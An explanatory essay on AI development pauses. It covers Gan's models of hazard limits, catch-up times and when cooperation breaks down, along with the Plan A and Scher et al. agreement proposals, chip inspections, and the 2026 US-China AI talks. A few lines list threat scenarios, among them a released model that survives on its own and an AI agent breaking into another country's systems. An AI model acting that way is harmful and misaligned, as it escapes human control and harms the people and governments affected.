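Without safety research, the hazard of using the final model would be about 57 times the limit, so researchers would have to halve it 5.8 times. If all computing power went to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole reduction about 17 months. That fits within the 30 months available, which are the 18 months of normal development plus the year of delay. But if safety research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, the work would take more than 34 months, and no policy could meet the limit within the 30 months.

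An ordinary one-year pause doesn't meet the limit in the scenario. Gan proposes a stricter plan in which companies devote all their computing power to safety for a year, then follow the development path they would have taken without the pause. Their computing power has quadrupled by then, so development needs only an eighth of it instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research. The plan works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%.

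Customers receive no AI services for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have had over five years. It is hard to imagine a government ordering this, or the public accepting it. But if the government could be sure that safety research was as productive as Gan assumes, seven and a half months of learning would be enough. Customers would keep some service during the development that followed, and would lose only 4.1% of the five-year value. Better evidence about safety research could therefore greatly reduce what customers lose under a strict limit.

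Delay can also make it impossible to stay within the monthly limit, even when a late pause would still reduce the total risk. At full speed, the hazard passes the limit at month 13.1, so a pause that starts after that cannot prevent the breach.

### If there can be only one pause

Gan's model supports an early pause, but its month 0 is when the Automated Coder arrives, which may still be years away. A country with only one pause therefore shouldn't necessarily use it now. If safety research were equally productive before month 0, a one-month pause in that period would be worth at most 0.119, compared with 0.117 at month 0. Pausing earlier would gain almost nothing, and it would lose a great deal if researchers learn less from today's models. The reason to wait is that researchers may learn more from stronger models, whereas in an epidemic, a government with a single temporary measure may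 wait because people are becoming immune.

Waiting is a mistake, however, if the later pause never happens. Suppose researchers would learn only a fifth as much from a one-year pause before month 0 as from one at month 0, but everything they learned would remain useful. On Gan's numbers, the early pause would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 59%, and the later one would lower it to 15%. Waiting is then better if the later pause is more than about 27% likely to happen. If the early pause did not prevent the later one, the two together would lower the chance of catastrophe to about 10%.

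A two-year pause might give a rival time to overtake the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion paper by Gan, puts the longest pause a leader could take alone at about 12 months. Gan also finds that, for a single pause, either no pause or the full year always keeps total risk at least as low as any length in between. Once a pause has begun, knowledge makes the current model safer, so each further month of pausing adds less danger.

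The choice therefore depends heavily on whether an early pause makes a later one more likely. The AI Futures Project expects the practice and precedent from an early pause to help, while Bostrom warns that a pause that seems pointless could make people less willing to try another. Neither offers evidence from AI, since no government has tried a pause. Short trials such as Anthropic's 14-day wait are a sensible compromise, because they provide practice without using up a year of the lead.

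## A pause agreed between two rival countries

A country that pauses AI development alone can wait only until a rival catches up. If both countries pause, neither gains on the other, and the pause could last for years. But each must be able to check that the other has stopped and discover any cheating early enough to respond.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft agreement led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored data centre. People could keep using existing models. The halt might last for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving alignment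 problems.

The draft also restricts research into better algorithms. It assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. Without the research restrictions, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and below one after three.

The AI Futures Project published a different proposal, Plan A, in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes its aim as delaying superintelligence until 2040. In the plan's scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029. They take joint control of new chips, locate existing ones and move them all into data centres that both can inspect. Companies keep training stronger models, but only up to a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. Development stops in 2035, when models match top human experts, and restarts in 2040.

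Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote parts of the plan, reports that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare. The plan estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. A secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

Lifland wants the United States to pause alone first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate either agreement. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead.

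### How long a rival needs to catch up

*Catch-up time* is how long a follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Li Gan assumes the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. Learning closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less as the gap shrinks.

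Let G be the capability gap, a the monthly progress from the follower's own research, and δ the share of the gap that learning closes each month. If a stays constant, the catch-up time is

ln(1 + δG/a) / δ.

For the catch-up time to be twice the follower's lag, learning from the leader must at first contribute about four times as much as the follower's own research. Gan infers this from an assumed lag of six months and catch-up time of 12 months, both taken from the AI Futures Project. Gan has no direct measurement of how much followers learn from leaders.

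During a shared pause the gap stays the same, but both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of computing power. A follower that secretly restarts after two years therefore has 16 times as much computing power as when the pause began, and its own research runs four times as fast. The amount it can learn from the leader has not changed. In the simple formula, quadrupling *a* cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to about five. Gan's full model, in which research also speeds up during the catch-up, gives 5.74 months.

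### Why cooperation can end

A shorter catch-up time leaves the leader less time to discover a secret restart. Whether the agreement survives depends on how much each country values cooperation, and Gan assigns these values to the possible outcomes:

| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
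| It keeps pausing while the rival advances | 0.6 |

The values depend on several assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over advanced AI is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one gets ahead unopposed. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one develops AI and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's total, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both develop AI, for example, each gets 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8, or 1.0.

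If monitors catch one country cheating in time, the other restarts and both race. Compared with racing, successful cheating gains a country 2.2 and honest cooperation gains it 1.5. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if it has more than a 68% chance of success (1.5 divided by 2.2), so monitors need at least a 32% chance of catching it before the follower catches up. With that minimum chance of detection, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

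As the catch-up time shrinks, monitors must work harder to keep the same chance of catching a country that cheats. But no country will accept a monitoring burden greater than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Monitoring cost per country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

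The cost of monitoring passes 1.5 at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. Monitoring could still deter cheating after that, but both countries would rather race than pay for it.

### What moves the date

The main example assumes a 36-month pause and a leader that can restart as soon as it discovers cheating. Gan also calculates how long cooperation lasts under other conditions.

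| Change to the example | Shortest workable catch-up time (months) | Cooperation lasts until month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | 18.9 |
| Leader needs one month to restart | 7.9 | 14.8 |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 8.9 | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 5.4 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 | Never |

Doubling the cost of monitoring rules out cooperation because the first day's cost would be 1.72, more than the 1.5 that each country gains. Halving it keeps the cost below 1.5 for almost the whole pause. The model stops at month 31.8 only because a country that cheated then would no longer have time to catch up before the scheduled restart.

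Joint safety research makes cooperation safer. In this version, the follower must do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors check that it does. Gan's simulations suggest that if both countries comply with the pause, this would cut the chance of catastrophe by about a third, from 10% to 6.8%. The lower risk makes cooperation slightly more valuable and cheating less tempting.

The restart delay, the time a government needs to respond to cheating, is an intervention delay within the agreement. Each month of it shortens cooperation by about four months. The leading country could lose much of the agreement's useful life if it sends its researchers home during the pause or has to debate whether the evidence of cheating is good enough.

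### How far to trust 18.9 months

The date depends heavily on the assumed risks, and either higher or lower risks can make an agreement harder to sustain. The risks assumed here are much milder than the 75% chance of catastrophe in Gan's main scenario for a single country. With that scenario's risks, a race would at first be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating by restarting. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after six months of safety research, and cooperation works from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead, the countries gain so little from cooperation that it ends almost immediately.

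Cooperation is also harder between similar rivals. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so no agreement is possible at the original cost of monitoring. An agreement could at least begin if monitoring cost half as much.

Two other assumptions make the model too pessimistic. Gan treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, but in the main example a leader that waited out the whole pause would still be the first to build an AI that outperforms top human experts, at month 39.6. The model also assumes that a cheating country can secretly restart its whole research programme, using all the chips it added during the pause. Plan A is meant to prevent this by keeping almost all chips under inspection.

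Suppose two equal countries pause and send all new chips to inspected sites, but one hides 1.5% of its chips and uses them only for research. By a rough calculation with Gan's equations, that country would need about eight years to match 12 months of progress at full speed. The plan's own estimate is similar, at more than a decade, but it is for a different milestone. Chips that accumulate under inspection do little to help a secret project, but a country that openly leaves the agreement can use them at once.

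In Gan's simulations, a 24-month shared pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80%, if the two countries race, to 7%. This assumes that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other's AI. If it doesn't, the same pause lowers the chance from 99% to 79%.

### Ways to lose the option

An agreement may become impossible before anyone seriously tries to negotiate it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett, who co-wrote the 2025 draft agreement, describes 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. They fall into four groups: failures to control hardware, weakening of compute limits, the creation of dangerous models, and political obstacles. Barnett also rates how hard each would be to reverse. The last column, which is not part of Barnett's classification, shows whether each problem grows with time, follows from a single event, or depends on a political decision.

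| What goes wrong | Group | Reversal | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms keep improving | Compute limits | Almost impossible | Time |
| New methods need far less training | Compute limits | Almost impossible | Time or event |
| Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Dangerous models | Almost impossible | Event |
| Someone releases such a model | Dangerous models | Almost impossible | Event |
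| Someone releases a model that can survive on its own | Dangerous models | Almost impossible | Event |
| Governments lose track of existing chips | Hardware | Difficult | Time |
| Chip production spreads to more places | Hardware | Difficult | Time |
| Developers can train across many small clusters | Compute limits | Difficult | Time |
| Research restrictions fail | Compute limits | Difficult | Time |
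| Society comes to depend on AI | Politics | Difficult | Time |
| Power spreads to more countries, or war breaks out | Politics | Difficult | Time or event |
| Someone defeats the monitoring of chips | Hardware | Reversible | Event |
| AI companies gain political influence | Politics | Reversible | Time |
| Countries refuse inspections | Politics | Reversible | Decision |
| Countries will not enforce the rules | Politics | Reversible | Decision |

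Most of the gradual problems make an agreement harder with each year of delay. For example, untraced chips accumulate, as they already have through smuggling. Single events can suddenly remove much of an agreement's value, even if governments have prepared well.

For two rival countries, the irreversible step is one of them training a catastrophically dangerous model, which happens before anyone publishes the weights. Training leaves many copies of the weights on many chips, and Barnett points out that nobody knows how to prove to another government that every copy is gone. The agreement would then have to control the use of models as well as their training, which means monitoring even small clusters of chips.

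Barnett argues for acting early because nobody can identify these points of no return in advance. The argument supports preparing inspections and tracking chips now more than it supports an immediate halt, although preparation alone does not stop a company from training a dangerous model.

### If inspections miss too much

Inspectors could begin with simple methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that they could count chips and install security cameras immediately if governments let them into data centres. Secret military sites would be the hardest to inspect. However, Barnett notes a precedent in the United States and the Soviet Union, which accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite their deep distrust of each other.

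Finding 98.5% of China's chips would be much harder than finding its large data centres. Epoch AI estimates that China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including 660,000 that smugglers had brought in. American inspectors could miss only about 28,000 of the total, so they would have to find at least 95% of the smuggled chips. Sales records would be little help in finding those, but a large hidden cluster would need a lot of electricity, which could help inspectors find it.

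If half of the smuggled chips went undetected, the eight years in the earlier calculation would shrink to about two and a half. That would be enough time to respond to a secret project, but too little for the five-year pause in Plan A. Scher and colleagues argue that inspectors must find existing chips even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on the number of hidden chips, not their share of the total.

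### A sudden jump afterwards

A long shared pause would build up a much larger overhang of chips than a one-year pause. At the growth rate Gan assumes, computing power would be 64 times as large after three years. Gan's equations imply that companies using it at full speed could then do 18 months of pre-pause development in about three and a half months. That would leave governments very little time to notice a problem and respond.

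An agreement can limit this jump if it stays in force after the pause. Under Plan A, for instance, both countries could keep the capability ceiling low and raise it slowly. The danger is greatest if the agreement collapses, because then nobody controls the pace. Astral Codex Ten calls collapse the biggest risk of going too slowly, and notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

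Limiting the number of chips would address both the jump and the shrinking catch-up time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if countries dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this because it would also end the safe use of existing models. A cap on new chips would be less drastic. If computing power stopped growing during the pause, the catch-up time in Gan's model would not shrink.

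### If only the cautious side stops

An early agreement could restrain the country that takes the danger seriously while the other quietly continues. Scher and colleagues accept that a halt fails if only cautious developers stop. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Even a pause by both countries might gain only a couple of years if nobody enforced it in other countries.

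This is a strong objection to a promise without inspections, and to a long American pause that begins before China has agreed to anything. It is a weaker objection to an agreement with working inspections, since either side can restart if the other cheats. China also has a reason to want such an agreement, because it is behind and a pause or a common ceiling would stop the United States from pulling further ahead. But a country's incentives depend on what it expects from a race. If the leader would win 55% of the control over advanced AI instead of 50%, the follower gains less from cooperating, and in Gan's model the agreement fails at month 10.8.

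The order of steps therefore matters. If both countries stopped now and took two years to prepare their monitoring, inspections would begin after cooperation fails in Gan's main example. Plan A avoids this by starting inspections years before its long pause, but companies keep building more capable models in the meantime.

Inspectors' findings are useful only if someone can act on them. A critique titled *AI 2040* objects that Plan A describes in detail how each country would watch the other's chips but has no procedures for making decisions. The 2025 draft leaves decisions to a council that begins with only two members, the United States and China, so that it can change the rules quickly. But two members can deadlock, and in Gan's model even a month of argument would do serious harm.

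### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China began formal talks on AI in September 2026. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported a proposal for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. A few days later, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) noted that President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails during the talks.

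After a three-day summit in Washington, the US and Chinese governments announced on 25 and 26 September that they would set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold another round of talks by November. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that some experts considered the steps important. On 11 November, Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the new dialogue had begun (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

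Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met again on 19 November in Shenzhen and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that they also agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. By 28 November, neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

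None of these announcements limits training or provides for counting chips or inspecting data centres. They resemble the first stage that Scher and colleagues propose, in which countries build trust and share information before accepting restrictions. Plan A's monitoring technology would be ready between late 2027 and late 2028 if work on it began now.

The incident channel could be useful sooner. If an AI agent from one country accidentally broke into the other's systems, a quick call might keep the other government from treating the break-in as an attack. The channel would do little to reveal a secret training project, since the government running the project would have no reason to report it.
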